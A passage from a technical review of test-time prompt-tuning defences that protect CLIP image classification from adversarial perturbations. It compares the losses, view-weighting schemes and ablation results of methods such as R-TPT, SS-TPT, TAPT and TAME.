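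This protection needs at least three selected views. With only two, the crop's reference is the attacked original, whatever the weights, because there is no other view to average. SS-TPT is in this position when it makes a single augmented view, so its robustness in that setting probably comes from how it combines predictions rather than from the loss.

The direction of the update also depends on whether the gradient passes through the reference. In the three-view example, the equal-shift step is about +0.126, towards the right class, if the code treats the reference as a fixed target, and about −0.092, towards the wrong class, if it does not. The sign changes because the attacked original is one of the three views in the loss. When the crops become more confident in the right class, the original's divergence from them grows, and the loss penalizes that. Kim and Um's equations do not specify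 which version they use, so anyone who reimplements SS-TPT should check the code. Marginal entropy does not have this ambiguity because the extra gradient terms cancel when all views share the plain average.

Kim and Um tested the consistency term by removing it from the complete method, using ResNet-50 on ten datasets at ε = 1/255. With weighted prediction, guided consistency raised robust accuracy from 45.5% to 46.8% and clean accuracy from 54.2% to 55.1%. Without weighted prediction, it raised robust accuracy from 40.8% to 42.0%. Weighted prediction alone added 4.7 points to robust accuracy, much more than guided consistency did.

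The gain was smaller when Kim and Um computed the weights from only one of the two scores. It was 0.6 points with the test of weak alterations and 0.9 with the measure of closeness to other views, and clean accuracy fell slightly in both cases. They also varied $\lambda$ on Caltech101, where robust accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and declined as $\lambda$ became smaller.

### What the ablations isolate

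SS-TPT's result supports guided consistency over no consistency. It does not show that R-TPT was wrong to drop the unguided term, and Sheng and colleagues' own ablation does not show that they were right. That ablation, on ResNet-50 at ε = 1/255, gave these robust accuracies (%):

| How the defence predicts | Eight specialised datasets, no tuning | The same, with tuning | ImageNet and four variants, no tuning | The same, with tuning |
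|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the original image alone | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Equal-weight average of the views | 41.3 | 44.3 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Reliability-weighted average | 44.3 | 45.8 | 33.4 | 35.4 |

The tuned figures and clean accuracies in the first row (55.2% clean on the specialised datasets and 47.2% on the ImageNet group) are identical to those that Sheng and colleagues report for the original TPT, which uses marginal entropy. The row may repeat the TPT results, in which case the ablation includes no test of pointwise entropy on its own. Or the two losses may have given the same accuracy to the first decimal place, in which case dropping the consistency term made no difference there. Either way, the row is not evidence that dropping the term helps.

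The other rows compare tuning with no tuning. In these rows, the update adds 1.5 to 2.0 points of robust accuracy once the defence weights its views by reliability, and a little over two points of clean accuracy. But no row tunes with marginal entropy and then averages the views. Judging the choice of loss requires that comparison, with the views, weights and optimiser step held fixed.

Later papers report similar tests, but not this one. Hai and colleagues' tuned baseline seems like the right comparison, but its scores are mostly those of untuned averaging. Kim and Um compare references on Caltech101, including the equal-weight average over all views, which makes the loss almost the same as marginal entropy at $\lambda = 1$. However, they include no version without a consistency term, so their comparison cannot show whether a poor reference is worse than none.

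Some papers also confuse the two losses. Hai and colleagues write TPT's loss as pointwise entropy, although the method averages the predictions first. *TTP* (2025), a defence that tunes padding around the image, says it follows marginal entropy minimisation but describes its loss as the average entropy of the padded views, which sounds more like pointwise entropy. A baseline's name is therefore not enough to tell which loss its code computes.

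R-TPT's loss has not become standard. Wang and colleagues minimise multi-view entropy in TAPT and add a term that aligns image features with stored statistics. *TAME* (2026), a later defence that combines several adversarially trained prompts, does the same.

An independent rerun casts doubt on how much the prompt update contributes. *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu et al., 2026) compared R-TPT with averaging the views without tuning, under a seven-step PGD attack. On ViT-B/16, averaging reached 51.6% robust accuracy over eight datasets and R-TPT reached 50.5%. On ViT-B/32, the figures were 48.3% and 47.9%. R-TPT also trailed by 1.9 and 1.5 points under two other attacks on ViT-B/16.

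These results conflict with Sheng and colleagues' comparison on ViT-B/16, where R-TPT beat plain averaging by 7.5 points. The attacks differed. Sheng and colleagues used 100 steps at ε = 4/255, while Zhu and colleagues' tables list ε = 1/255, although their description of the set-up gives 4/255. A weaker attack leaves less damage for tuning to repair. The baselines also differed, with plain averaging scoring 61.1% on clean images in the rerun and 58.4% in Sheng and colleagues' test. The benefit of R-TPT's update and weighting therefore seems to depend on the attack's strength and how the views are made.

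### Low entropy does not mean a correct answer

All of these losses contain an entropy term, which rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is correct. If every selected view favors the wrong class, minimizing either marginal or pointwise entropy pushes the prompt further towards that class, so the loss falls as the error gets worse.

Hai and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is a real risk for the attacked image itself. On ViT-B/16, the attack usually pushed the true class out of the top few predictions, not just into second place, so sharpening the prediction cannot bring the true class back.

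Crops can be confidently wrong even without an attack. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026), an audit of the selection rule used in test-time adaptation generally, gives the example of a crop that covers 8% of the picture and shows only background, yet gets a confident prediction and displaces a view that contains the object. The audit attributes this to augmentation making CLIP overconfident as well as noisier.

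Its remedy uses the position and size of the crop box, which are already available when the view is cropped. It ranks an image's views separately by confidence, measured by entropy, and by crop area, then combines the two ranks with an adjustable weight. Ranks are necessary because entropy and area have different units.

The crop box does not depend on how CLIP responds, so an attacker who changes pixel values cannot affect it. But the uncropped original has the largest area, and under attack it often has the lowest entropy too, so it would come near the top of both rankings. A defence that used this rule would have to exclude the original or lower its rank.

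Zhu and colleagues also argue that confidence cannot distinguish an adversarial error from real agreement. Their defence, RITA, uses optimal transport to compare the whole set of views with several text descriptions of each class. Optimal transport matches two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Here, the distance between view $n$ and description $m$ is one minus the cosine similarity of their features, and every view carries equal weight. RITA predicts the class with the smallest total distance, after an adjustment based on features from earlier images.

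They support this with a formula for the squared transport distance $W_2^2$ between the views' features and a class's text features:

$$W_2^2 \approx \|\mu_x - \mu_z\|^2 + \mathfrak{B}^2(\Sigma_x, \Sigma_z)$$

The first term is the distance between the two sets' means, and the second measures the mismatch between their spreads, written as covariance matrices $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_z$. The formula is exact for Gaussian distributions and a lower bound for others. Zhu and colleagues conclude that TPT and R-TPT match only the means, which leaves an attacker free to distort the spread. This conclusion does not fit R-TPT well, because pointwise entropy uses each view's prediction separately and never averages the views' features, so outliers affect it differently.

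On ViT-B/16, RITA reached 52.7% robust accuracy, 2.2 points above R-TPT and 1.1 above plain averaging. A second tuning step improved its accuracy, but four steps lowered it slightly, so more optimisation of a label-free objective does not always help.

*ATAC* (2025), another augmentation-based defence, makes a related criticism of R-TPT, that a confidently wrong adversarial view can mislead the final answer when predictions are aggregated. Minimising pointwise entropy leaves such a view almost unchanged, so the aggregation weights have to discount it.

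### What a text-prompt update can change

The text prompt plays no part in computing the image feature, so an update moves only the class features, whatever the loss.

Updating the prompt has a limited effect on predictions because the same four prompt vectors precede every class name. If an update moves all the class features by the same amount in the same direction, every cosine similarity changes almost equally and the softmax probabilities barely change. Only the part of the update that affects classes differently can change a prediction.

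In the worked example, at a temperature of 0.01, the attacked view's 98% confidence in the wrong class corresponds to a lead of about 0.039 in cosine similarity. The crop's 80% confidence in the right class corresponds to a lead of 0.014. To correct the attacked view, the prompt would have to close a gap nearly three times the crop's margin. If the attack reached 99.99% confidence, the gap would be about 0.092. Crops close to the boundary are much easier to correct, so tuning mostly helps by improving their predictions.

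This explains why tuning without averaging the views barely helped on ResNet-50. On ViT-B/32, however, Zhu and colleagues found that TPT raised robust accuracy from 4.7% to 37.8%. Vision Transformers may keep the attacked feature closer to the boundary at a budget of 1/255, so that a small shift is enough for many images. A small shift is evidently not enough at 4/255, where TPT did not help.

A defence can move the image feature by tuning something on the image side, as TAPT and TTP do. TTP first checks whether an image looks adversarial by measuring how far padding shifts its features. It then tunes the padding values for the images it flags, minimising entropy over the confident views. The padded image passes through the image encoder again, so tuning the padding changes the feature directly.

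Moving the feature does not guarantee a better defence, since the loss still has no label to determine where the feature should go. Sheng and colleagues tried other sets of parameters for R-TPT on the DTD texture dataset, and text prompts gave the best robust accuracy. Kim and Um found only slight differences on Caltech101 when SS-TPT tuned an encoder or visual prompts instead.

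## Combining the views into one prediction

After the prompt update, the defence has one class distribution for each view and must combine them into a single prediction. If it averages 63 augmented views and the attacked original with equal weights, the original contributes 1/64 of the result. Even if the original puts all its probability on one wrong class, it can change the prediction only when the augmented views' average favours the right class over that one by less than 1/63, or 1.6 percentage points. With 15 augmented views, the limit rises to 1/15, or 6.7 points.

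That limit holds only if the defence averages probabilities. Some code averages logits instead, and logits have no upper bound. Suppose that in a two-class problem, 15 crops each favour the right class by a logit margin of 0.5, and the attacked original favours the wrong class by 9.2, which corresponds to 99.99% confidence. The margins sum to 7.5 − 9.2 = −1.7, so averaging logits gives the wrong class, whereas averaging probabilities gives the right class with 58%.

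With 63 views, the attacked original alone determines few predictions, so weights that only suppressed it would add little. Weighting can also help by discounting crops that don't contain the object, which matters on clean images too.

### R-TPT's reliability weight

R-TPT rates a view by how close its image feature lies to the features of other views. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of views, finds the $K$ views most similar to view $i$ (leaving out $i$ itself), and averages those $K$ similarities:

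$$r_i = \sum_{j \in N_K(i)} \frac{\cos(f_i, f_j)}{K}$$

Here $N_K(i)$ is the set of those $K$ neighbours and $r_i$ is the reliability. A softmax turns the reliabilities into weights, and the answer is the weighted average of the predictions:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j)}, \qquad p_{\text{final}} = \sum_i w_i\, p^i$$

Crops of the same object should have similar image features, while the features of an attacked original or a crop of empty background should differ from them. The weights depend only on image features, so they don't change when the text prompt is tuned or CLIP is given a different list of classes.

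Sheng and colleagues varied $K$ from 10 to 30 on the DTD texture dataset, and neither clean nor robust accuracy changed much. A $K$ as large as the batch would still give the views different weights, although they state that the weights would be equal. If 63 crops have a similarity of 0.85 to one another and 0.55 to the attacked original, averaging over all the other views gives each crop a score of 0.845 and the original a score of 0.55. The choice of $K$ matters when several views are bad in the same way.

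### The missing temperature

The same example shows a problem with the printed softmax, which barely reduces the attacked original's influence. With reliabilities of 0.85 for a crop and 0.55 for the original, the original gets $e^{-0.30} \approx 0.74$ times the weight of a crop. Its share of the final average is 1.2%, compared with 1.6% under equal weights.

Sheng and colleagues plot the weights for an attacked ImageNet image, and the original's weight is close to zero. A softmax over raw cosine similarities cannot produce a weight that low. Similarities range from −1 to 1, so the original would get at least 0.2% of the total weight, about a seventh of an equal share. The code behind the plot probably divides the reliabilities by a temperature first, as CLIP does with its own similarities, but the paper describes only a softmax and gives no temperature.

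The table shows how different temperatures would affect the 64-view example. The last column compares a crop at 0.85 with a slightly less typical crop at 0.80.

| Temperature | Weight of the attacked original | Weight ratio of the two crops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as printed) | 1.2% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.08% | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.004% | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | practically zero | 148 |

A temperature of 0.1 is low enough to remove the attacked original. At 0.01, a few of the most typical crops would determine the prediction, losing most of the benefit of having 64 views. Implementing the formula as printed gives something close to plain ensembling, so the temperature is worth checking in the released code.

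Hai and colleagues use an unscaled softmax in A-TPT without this difficulty because their score, the total variation of a view's attention map, has a wider range. In their examples, some views have weights above 0.1 and others below 0.01. A tenfold ratio between weights requires a score gap of about 2.3, which total variation can reach but cosine similarity cannot, since two cosine similarities differ by at most 2.

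### SS-TPT's two scores

Kim and Um's SS-TPT gives each view a stability score and a suitability score, rescales both scores to the same range, and mixes them.

Stability compares CLIP's prediction for a view $x_i$ with its prediction for the weakly altered copy $\tilde x_i$, using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

$$S_i^{\text{stab}} = \frac{1}{D_{\text{JS}}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(\tilde x_i)\big) + \eta}$$

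The JS divergence averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero when the distributions are identical and at most about 0.69 nats. The small constant $\eta$ prevents division by zero.

Suitability is the inverse of the view's mean distance to the other views, where the distance between two normalised features is $d_{ij} = 2 - 2\cos(f_i, f_j)$:

$$S_i^{\text{suit}} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d_{ij} + \eta}$$

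This is R-TPT's idea with all $n-1$ other views as neighbours. The printed formula sums over the set that elsewhere contains only the three low-entropy views chosen for the loss. However, the text refers to the other views in general, and the final prediction needs a weight for all 16 views. Taken literally, the formula would compare every crop with only three views, one of which could be the attacked original.

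SS-TPT then applies min-max scaling to each score, which sets the lowest view to 0 and the highest to 1. With the scaled scores written $\bar S_i$, the combined score and the weight are

$$Z_i = 0.4\,\bar S_i^{\text{suit}} + 0.6\,\bar S_i^{\text{stab}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(Z_i/0.25)}{\sum_j \exp(Z_j/0.25)}$$

Since $Z$ lies between 0 and 1, the best view can get at most $e^{4} \approx 55$ times the weight of the worst. If the attacked original scores 0 and 15 crops score 1, the original gets 0.12% of the weight, compared with 6.25% under equal weights. If the crops score 0.6 each, it gets 0.6%, which is also small enough to ignore.

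Kim and Um averaged the combined score of the original image over 500 random images from each of ImageNet, ImageNet-S and ImageNet-R. This average was the highest of all the views on clean images and fell to near zero under attack. The original probably scores highest on clean images because every crop is a part of it, which puts it near the centre of the group of views. Its high score helps protect clean accuracy, since the least altered view then counts most.

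Because min-max scaling is relative, the worst view gets 0 and the best gets 1 even if all 16 views are almost equally good. Taking the inverse of the divergence also spreads the scores unevenly. Divergences of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 become stabilities of 1,000, 100 and 20, which scale to 1, 0.08 and 0. A view with a small divergence can therefore score almost as low as the worst one.

On Caltech101 with ResNet-50, replacing min-max scaling with z-scores (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) lowered robust accuracy from 81.0% to 78.9%. Replacing the JS divergence with a symmetric KL divergence lowered it by only 0.2 points, and replacing inverse mean distance with mean similarity lowered it by 0.4. Kim and Um attribute the 0.4-point drop to mean similarity ignoring feature norms and local density. But the features have length one, so the mean distance equals two minus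 twice the mean similarity. Both versions therefore rank the views identically and differ only in the spacing of their scores. Accuracy was highest at a temperature of 0.25 and stayed stable over a wide range around it.

### What stability rewards

Stability has a bias towards confident views. In a two-class problem, if a slight alteration changes the logit lead by $\Delta$, the divergence is approximately

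$$D_{\text{JS}} \approx \frac{\Delta^2\, p(1-p)}{8}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the leading class. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 at 60% confidence and 0.02 at 98%. For the same change in lead, the confident view therefore looks about twelve times as stable, whether or not it is right.

CLIP is usually very confident about an attacked original, so the original scores badly only if the weak alteration disturbs its prediction far more than it disturbs a crop's. For example, if a crop at 80% confidence loses 0.5 of its lead, an original at 98% has to lose about 1.2 before its stability falls below the crop's. The near-zero scores that Kim and Um measured suggest that perturbations computed on plain CLIP are that fragile. Perturbations designed to withstand small rotations and shifts may not be.

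Their ablation measures how much each score adds to the final prediction, using ResNet-50 with 15 augmented views over ten datasets. The values are accuracies in per cent, and the results in the last two columns also use the guided consistency term in the loss.

| Scores that set the weights | Clean | Robust | Clean, with consistency | Robust, with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 53.8 | 40.8 | – | – |
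| Stability only | 53.0 | 44.8 | 52.4 | 45.4 |
| Suitability only | 53.9 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 46.3 |
| Both | 54.2 | 45.5 | 55.1 | 46.8 |

Suitability accounts for nearly all of the gain in robust accuracy here. Adding stability raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 points without the consistency term and 0.5 with it, while the weak copies double the number of images that CLIP has to encode. The stronger argument for stability is the 1.5-point gain in clean accuracy in the last row.

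Stability is worth computing when there are few views. With one augmented view, only stability can distinguish the two images. The more stable image has a $Z$ that is 0.6 higher, which gives it $e^{2.4} \approx 11$ times the weight of the other, or 92% of the total. SS-TPT therefore in effect picks the more stable image. In this setting, it reached 25.8% robust accuracy over the ten datasets, compared with 10.1% for R-TPT and 3.2% for plain ensembling.

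### When corrupted views agree with one another

R-TPT's reliability and SS-TPT's suitability both assume that corrupted views are isolated. Kim and Um acknowledge that if several corrupted views lie close together and behave consistently, they can get high scores despite being wrong. They call this case rare and suggest adding spatial cues, such as how consistently local regions behave across views.

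In a constructed example with 16 views, the corrupted views have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, the sound views have a similarity of 0.80 to one another, and the similarity between any corrupted view and any sound one is 0.55. The corrupted views are also more stable, with a divergence of 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the sound views.

| | 6 corrupted, 10 sound | 7 corrupted, 9 sound |
|---|---|---|
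| Suitability before scaling (corrupted / sound) | 1.58 / 1.67 | 1.72 / 1.58 |
| Scaled suitability | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Scaled stability | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Combined score | 0.6 / 0.4 | 1 / 0 |
| Total weight of the corrupted views | 57% | 98% |
| Their total under equal weights | 38% | 44% |

In both cases the corrupted views are a minority and would hold a minority of the weight if all views counted equally, but SS-TPT weights them heavily enough to determine the prediction. One extra corrupted view completely reverses the suitability scores, because min-max scaling stretches a small difference to the full range. Real views would vary more, so the change would be less abrupt. The attacked original would be in the high-scoring group, so its score would look like that of a clean image and would not reveal the attack.

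R-TPT fails at a different point, which depends on $K$. A corrupted view counts as fully reliable once it has $K$ corrupted neighbours. With 64 views and $K = 20$, a group of 21 corrupted views is enough. At the similarities above, each of them scores 0.95, while the 43 sound views score 0.80. Averaging over all the other views would instead give the sound views 0.72 and the corrupted ones 0.68. The corrupted group would hold 36% of the weight at a temperature of 1 and 69% at 0.1, so a low temperature that removes a lone outlier also gives a tight group more weight.

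An attack computed on plain CLIP should seldom create such a group, but an ordinary image can, for example when many of its crops show the same stretch of sky.

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, explicitly assume that a single view is bad. Their method, SAFER, is an add-on for general image classifiers that keep updating themselves during use, rather than for CLIP prompts. It scores each view by the average correlation of its features with those of every other view, sets negative scores to zero and discards the lowest-scoring view. It then weights the remaining views in proportion to their scores, without a softmax.

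Every augmentation in SAFER includes a blur or a filter that removes fine detail. This weakens the perturbation in all the copies and leaves it mainly in the original, which is a reason to expect only one bad view. The augmentations in R-TPT and SS-TPT are not guaranteed to weaken the perturbation in this way. Koziak and Guo argue that SAFER still copes with several corrupted views, since low agreement reduces the weight of any that remain. But the reduction is mild, as a view that scores 0.55 keeps 65% of the weight of one that scores 0.85.

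Mild weights do less damage when the corrupted views cluster. If SAFER's scores were the mean similarities in the 7-of-16 example, the method would discard an uncorrupted view, but the corrupted views would get 48% of the weight, compared with 98% under SS-TPT. SAFER cannot run unchanged on a single image because it standardises each feature across a batch of test images, and the standard deviation of a batch of one is zero.

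A-TPT's attention-map score avoids the clustering problem because it is computed separately for each view, without rewarding agreement. It can still overrate a corrupted view whose attention map happens to be smooth. A-TPT also averages only the tenth of the views that pass its confidence filter. If the attacked original passes, it is one of about six views. With equal weights, it could overturn an average lead of up to 20 percentage points among the five crops. Good weights therefore matter more in A-TPT than in a defence that averages all 64 views.

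### What R-TPT's ablation says about the value of tuning

In the ResNet-50 ablation by Sheng and colleagues, tuning also affects clean accuracy, so the table lists both clean and robust accuracy. The robust averages include the suspect Aircraft column, but excluding it does not change the pattern.

| How the defence predicts | Prompt tuning | Clean, eight datasets | Robust, eight datasets | Clean, ImageNet and four variants |
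|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image alone | no | 53.2 | 2.4 | 44.2 |
| Original image alone | yes | 55.2 | 3.6 | 47.2 |
| Equal weights | no | 50.6 | 41.3 | 42.7 |
| Equal weights | yes | 53.3 | 44.3 | 46.7 |
| Reliability weights | no | 51.6 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Reliability weights | yes | 53.7 | 45.8 | 47.1 |

Ensembling the views by plain averaging raises robust accuracy by 38.9 points, which is 90% of the full method's 43.4-point gain. Reliability weights add another 3.0 points. Tuning also adds 3.0 points to plain averaging, but only 1.5 when the weights are already in use, so the two evidently correct some of the same images.

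Tuning has a slightly larger effect on clean accuracy, at 2.1 points. On the specialised datasets, weighted ensembling without tuning lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 points relative to undefended CLIP, while adding tuning raises it to 0.5 points above undefended CLIP. Tuning but predicting from the original image alone gives even higher clean accuracy, 55.2%, but almost no robustness. On ImageNet and its variants, the full method's clean accuracy is within 0.1 points of this single-image version's, so averaging views lowers clean accuracy mainly on the specialised datasets.

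Tuning may help more with fewer views. In Kim and Um's tests with 15 augmented views, plain ensembling without tuning reached 34.2% robust accuracy over ten datasets. Their ablation row with equal weights and no guided consistency, which appears to include a tuning step on pointwise entropy, reached 40.8%. Part of this 6.6-point difference may come from the averaging method rather than tuning. They describe their ensembling baseline as averaging logits, which gives a confident prediction on the attacked original more influence, while SS-TPT averages probabilities.

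The reliability weights add almost no computation compared with the prompt update, because R-TPT computes them from existing image features. With 63 views, using the weights without prompt tuning gives 44.3% robust and 51.6% clean accuracy, compared with 45.8% and 53.7% for the full method.

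## Aligning image features with stored statistics

R-TPT and SS-TPT get most of their robustness from averaging many views, but TAPT has no averaging step. The algorithm Wang and colleagues published ends with an updated prompt, so the final prediction apparently comes from the test image alone, as in the original TPT. TAPT therefore has to correct CLIP's prediction for the attacked image itself, which it does mainly by moving the image feature.

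### Why visual prompts can move the image feature

ViT-B/16 turns a picture into 196 patch vectors and one class token, which becomes the image feature. A visual prompt adds a few learned vectors to this sequence. Leaving out normalisation, the feed-forward block and the split into attention heads, one layer changes the class token $t$ to

$$t' = t + \sum_j a_j V z_j + \sum_k b_k V v_k$$

Here $z_j$ are the image's own vectors, $v_k$ are the prompt vectors, $V$ is a fixed matrix, and the attention weights $a_j$ and $b_k$ add up to 1. Changing a prompt vector changes the last sum directly and also changes how much attention shifts from the patches to the prompt. This changes the class token, and therefore the image feature $f$, while the encoder's weights stay the same.

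For a small update, the lead of the right class over a wrong one changes by approximately

$$\Delta(\text{lead}) \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\Delta f \cdot (g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}) + f \cdot (\Delta g_{\text{right}} - \Delta g_{\text{wrong}})\Big]$$

A text prompt does not enter the image encoder, so tuning it changes only the text features. Tuning a visual prompt changes the image feature, so it can push an attacked feature back across the decision boundary without moving the boundary.

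The robustness of training-time defences can depend heavily on whether the prompt is textual or visual. Li (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, proposed APT, which trains a text prompt with both encoders frozen. *TAME* reports tests of a text prompt trained this way on ImageNet, using ViT-B/16 and 100 PGD steps at ε = 1/255. Its robust accuracy averaged 2.0% over eleven datasets, compared with 4.5% for undefended CLIP and 20.8% for a visual prompt trained in the same way.

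Text prompts do help when the image features are already robust. Kim and Um reproduce results for APT on ResNet-50 at the same budget, averaged over eight datasets. On the ordinary CLIP encoder, APT reached 2.6% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy fell to 11.4%. On an adversarially trained encoder, APT raised robust accuracy from 37.0% to 46.4%.

R-TPT can rely on text prompts because its final answer comes mostly from crops, whose features the attack has damaged much less.

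### TAPT step by step

Two steps happen once, before deployment, and the rest happen for every test image.

1. APT trains a starting prompt on labelled ImageNet images for 100 epochs, with an attack of two PGD steps of size 1/255.
2. The defender runs ImageNet through CLIP's image encoder and stores the mean and variance of the features at each layer.
3. When a test image arrives, TAPT makes a batch of 64 views and selects about six of them with TPT's confidence filter.
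4. It computes a loss with two parts: the marginal entropy of the selected views and the distance between their feature statistics and the stored ones.
5. The AdamW optimiser takes one step on the prompt with a learning rate of 0.0005, a tenth of R-TPT's.
6. CLIP classifies the image with the updated prompt, and TAPT restores the starting prompt before the next image.

For the alignment part, let $z_l(x_b)$ be the features of view $b$ at layer $l$ under the current prompt, and let $B$ be the set of selected views. TAPT computes

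$$\mu_l = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} z_l(x_b), \qquad \sigma_l^2 = \frac{1}{|B|-1}\sum_{b \in B}\big(z_l(x_b) - \mu_l\big)^2$$

It then measures the distance to the stored "adversarial" statistics over the $M$ layers:

$$D_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\Big(\|\mu_l - \mu_{\text{adv},l}\|_1 + \|\sigma_l^2 - \sigma^2_{\text{adv},l}\|_1\Big)$$

The notation $\|\cdot\|_1$ means the sum of absolute differences over all entries. $D_{\text{clean}}$ has the same form but uses the stored "clean" statistics. The full loss adds a weighted sum of the two distances to the marginal entropy $\mathcal{H}(\bar p)$ of the selected views:

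$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAPT}} = \mathcal{H}(\bar p) + (1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,D_{\text{adv}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

### What the statistics contain

The three sets of statistics differ in their images and in the prompt that the encoder used:

| Statistics | Images | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Current | about six views of the test image | the prompt under adjustment |
| "Adversarial" | ImageNet | the prompt that APT trained on attacked images |
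| "Clean" | ImageNet | a prompt from ordinary tuning on unaltered images |

The names thus refer to how the defender trained the prompt. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they also attacked the ImageNet images before computing the "adversarial" set. Their algorithm listing also uses a standard deviation where the equations use a variance. Both points are worth checking in the code before reimplementing TAPT.

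The stored mean averages over a thousand classes, so it contains almost no information about which class a test image belongs to. Alignment can only move a feature back towards the region where ImageNet features usually lie. The current variance is also probably smaller than the stored variance even without an attack, because it is computed across a few crops of one image, while the stored variance is computed across many images.

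At α = 0.5, the alignment loss pulls stray entries back into the range between the stored clean and adversarial values but is the same everywhere within that range, so α works less like a blending weight than it appears to. For example, if an entry of the mean has a stored clean value of 0.20 and a stored adversarial value of 0.30, its loss is 0.05 anywhere between them and the gradient there is zero. At 0.50, the loss is 0.25 and the gradient pulls the entry down towards 0.30.

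The loss is lowest exactly at the adversarial value when α is above 0.5, and exactly at the clean value when α is below 0.5. Outside the range between these two values, the gradient is the same for every α. With a squared distance, the minimum would instead move smoothly from one value to the other as α changed.

Alignment also requires visual prompts. The statistics come only from the image encoder, so the alignment loss has zero gradient with respect to a separate text prompt.

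### Three prompt designs

Wang and colleagues tested three ways of placing the prompts. The visual-only design tunes vectors in the image encoder and keeps the text template fixed. The joint design learns text vectors and a projection that converts them into visual ones. The independent design learns separate vectors for each encoder, so only the entropy loss updates its text vectors. In the joint design, the alignment gradient also reaches the text vectors through the projection.

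All three designs insert two new vectors per encoder at each of the first nine layers. For ViT-B/16, the visual-only design has about 14,000 tunable parameters and the independent design about 23,000, compared with about 2,000 in R-TPT.

The table shows average robust accuracy (%) over ImageNet and ten other datasets under AutoAttack at ε = 1/255. "Start" means the ImageNet-trained prompt without a test-time update. The last column shows how much the update raised average clean accuracy on ViT-B/16, in percentage points.

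| Design | ViT-B/16, start | ViT-B/16, TAPT | ViT-B/32, start | ViT-B/32, TAPT | Clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 16.3 | 48.9 | 10.5 | 44.6 | 9.6 |
| Joint | 15.6 | 41.5 | 11.0 | 42.4 | 0.8 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 53.8 | 11.0 | 49.0 | 10.4 |

Undefended CLIP scored at most 0.1% on either encoder. Adding text vectors helped when they were separate from the visual ones and hurt when the two were tied together. Wang and colleagues attribute the joint design's weakness to the difficulty of optimising both sets of vectors together.

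The gain in clean accuracy mostly makes up for accuracy lost in adversarial training. With the independent design, the starting prompt classified only 17.2% of clean EuroSAT images correctly. TAPT raised this to 48.3%, above undefended CLIP's 42.2%. On the action dataset UCF101, clean accuracy rose from 52.7% to 64.4%. On ImageNet, where the starting prompt had been trained, it rose only from 63.8% to 65.8%.

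AutoAttack did more damage than PGD to the starting prompts. On ViT-B/16, the independent starting prompt's average robust accuracy was 22.7% under PGD and 17.2% under AutoAttack. Oddly, TAPT scored higher against AutoAttack (53.8%) than against PGD (48.1%), which can happen when the attacker computes perturbations on a model other than the defended one.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number and placement of the prompt vectors on ImageNet. Robust accuracy under PGD was 43.3% with prompts in three layers and 49.9% with prompts in nine. In the version of this study in *TAME*, it was 52.9% with prompts in all twelve layers. Raising the prompt length from two vectors to four gave 53.4%, but eight vectors gave 48.1%. The published default of nine layers and two vectors is therefore not the best setting for ImageNet.

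### What each part of the loss contributes

An ablation on ImageNet tests the two parts of TAPT's loss separately. It almost certainly uses the independent design on ViT-B/32 under PGD, since its scores match the ones for that set-up.

| Test-time loss | Robust accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting prompt only) | 21.2 |
| Entropy | 38.3 |
| Alignment | 28.7 |
| Entropy and alignment | 48.2 |

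The entropy loss alone adds 17.1 points and alignment alone adds 7.6, while the two together add 27.0, slightly more than the sum. One explanation may be that alignment makes the features look ordinary again without indicating a class, which would give the entropy loss a better starting point. However, these results come from only one dataset, the same one used to compute the stored statistics.

TAPT's gain from minimizing entropy is large compared with the 1.2 points that prompt tuning without view averaging added on ResNet-50. Visual prompts are one likely reason, because they let the entropy gradient change the image feature too. The encoder may be another, since Zhu and colleagues also saw a large gain from the original TPT on ViT-B/32. The TAPT ablation does not include a run that starts from an ordinary prompt, so it does not measure how much the adversarially trained starting prompt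 contributes to this gain.

### TAME: a bank of prompts and a router

TAME, a May 2026 extension of TAPT by the same group, argues that one prompt has too little capacity to counter perturbations that vary from image to image. It replaces the single starting prompt with five "expert" prompts, each with its own visual and text vectors, and adds a small network, the router, that mixes them for each image.

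The router reads the $T$ vectors that the frozen encoder produces for the image. It gives every vector a score for each expert, converts the scores into proportions with a softmax, and averages the proportions over the vectors. If $\pi_e$ is the resulting weight of expert $e$ and $P^e$ is its prompt, the mixed prompt is

$$\pi_e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}\big(G_t\big)_e, \qquad \tilde P = \sum_{e=1}^{5} \pi_e P^e$$

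where $G_t$ holds the router's five scores for vector $t$. The encoder still receives one prompt of the same size as any single expert. At test time, the optimiser updates both the experts and the router, again in one step.

TAME keeps TAPT's entropy and alignment losses and adds two penalties to stop the router from relying on one expert and the experts from becoming copies of each other. For $E$ experts, they are

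$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Big(\bar\pi_e - \frac{1}{E}\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{2}{E(E-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big[\cos(P^i, P^j)\big]_+$$

Here $\bar\pi_e$ is the average weight of expert $e$ over the selected views. With five experts, the balance penalty is 0 when each has a fifth of the weight and 0.16 when one has all of it. The diversity penalty averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of experts and ignores negative values, so it does not penalize experts that point in opposite directions.

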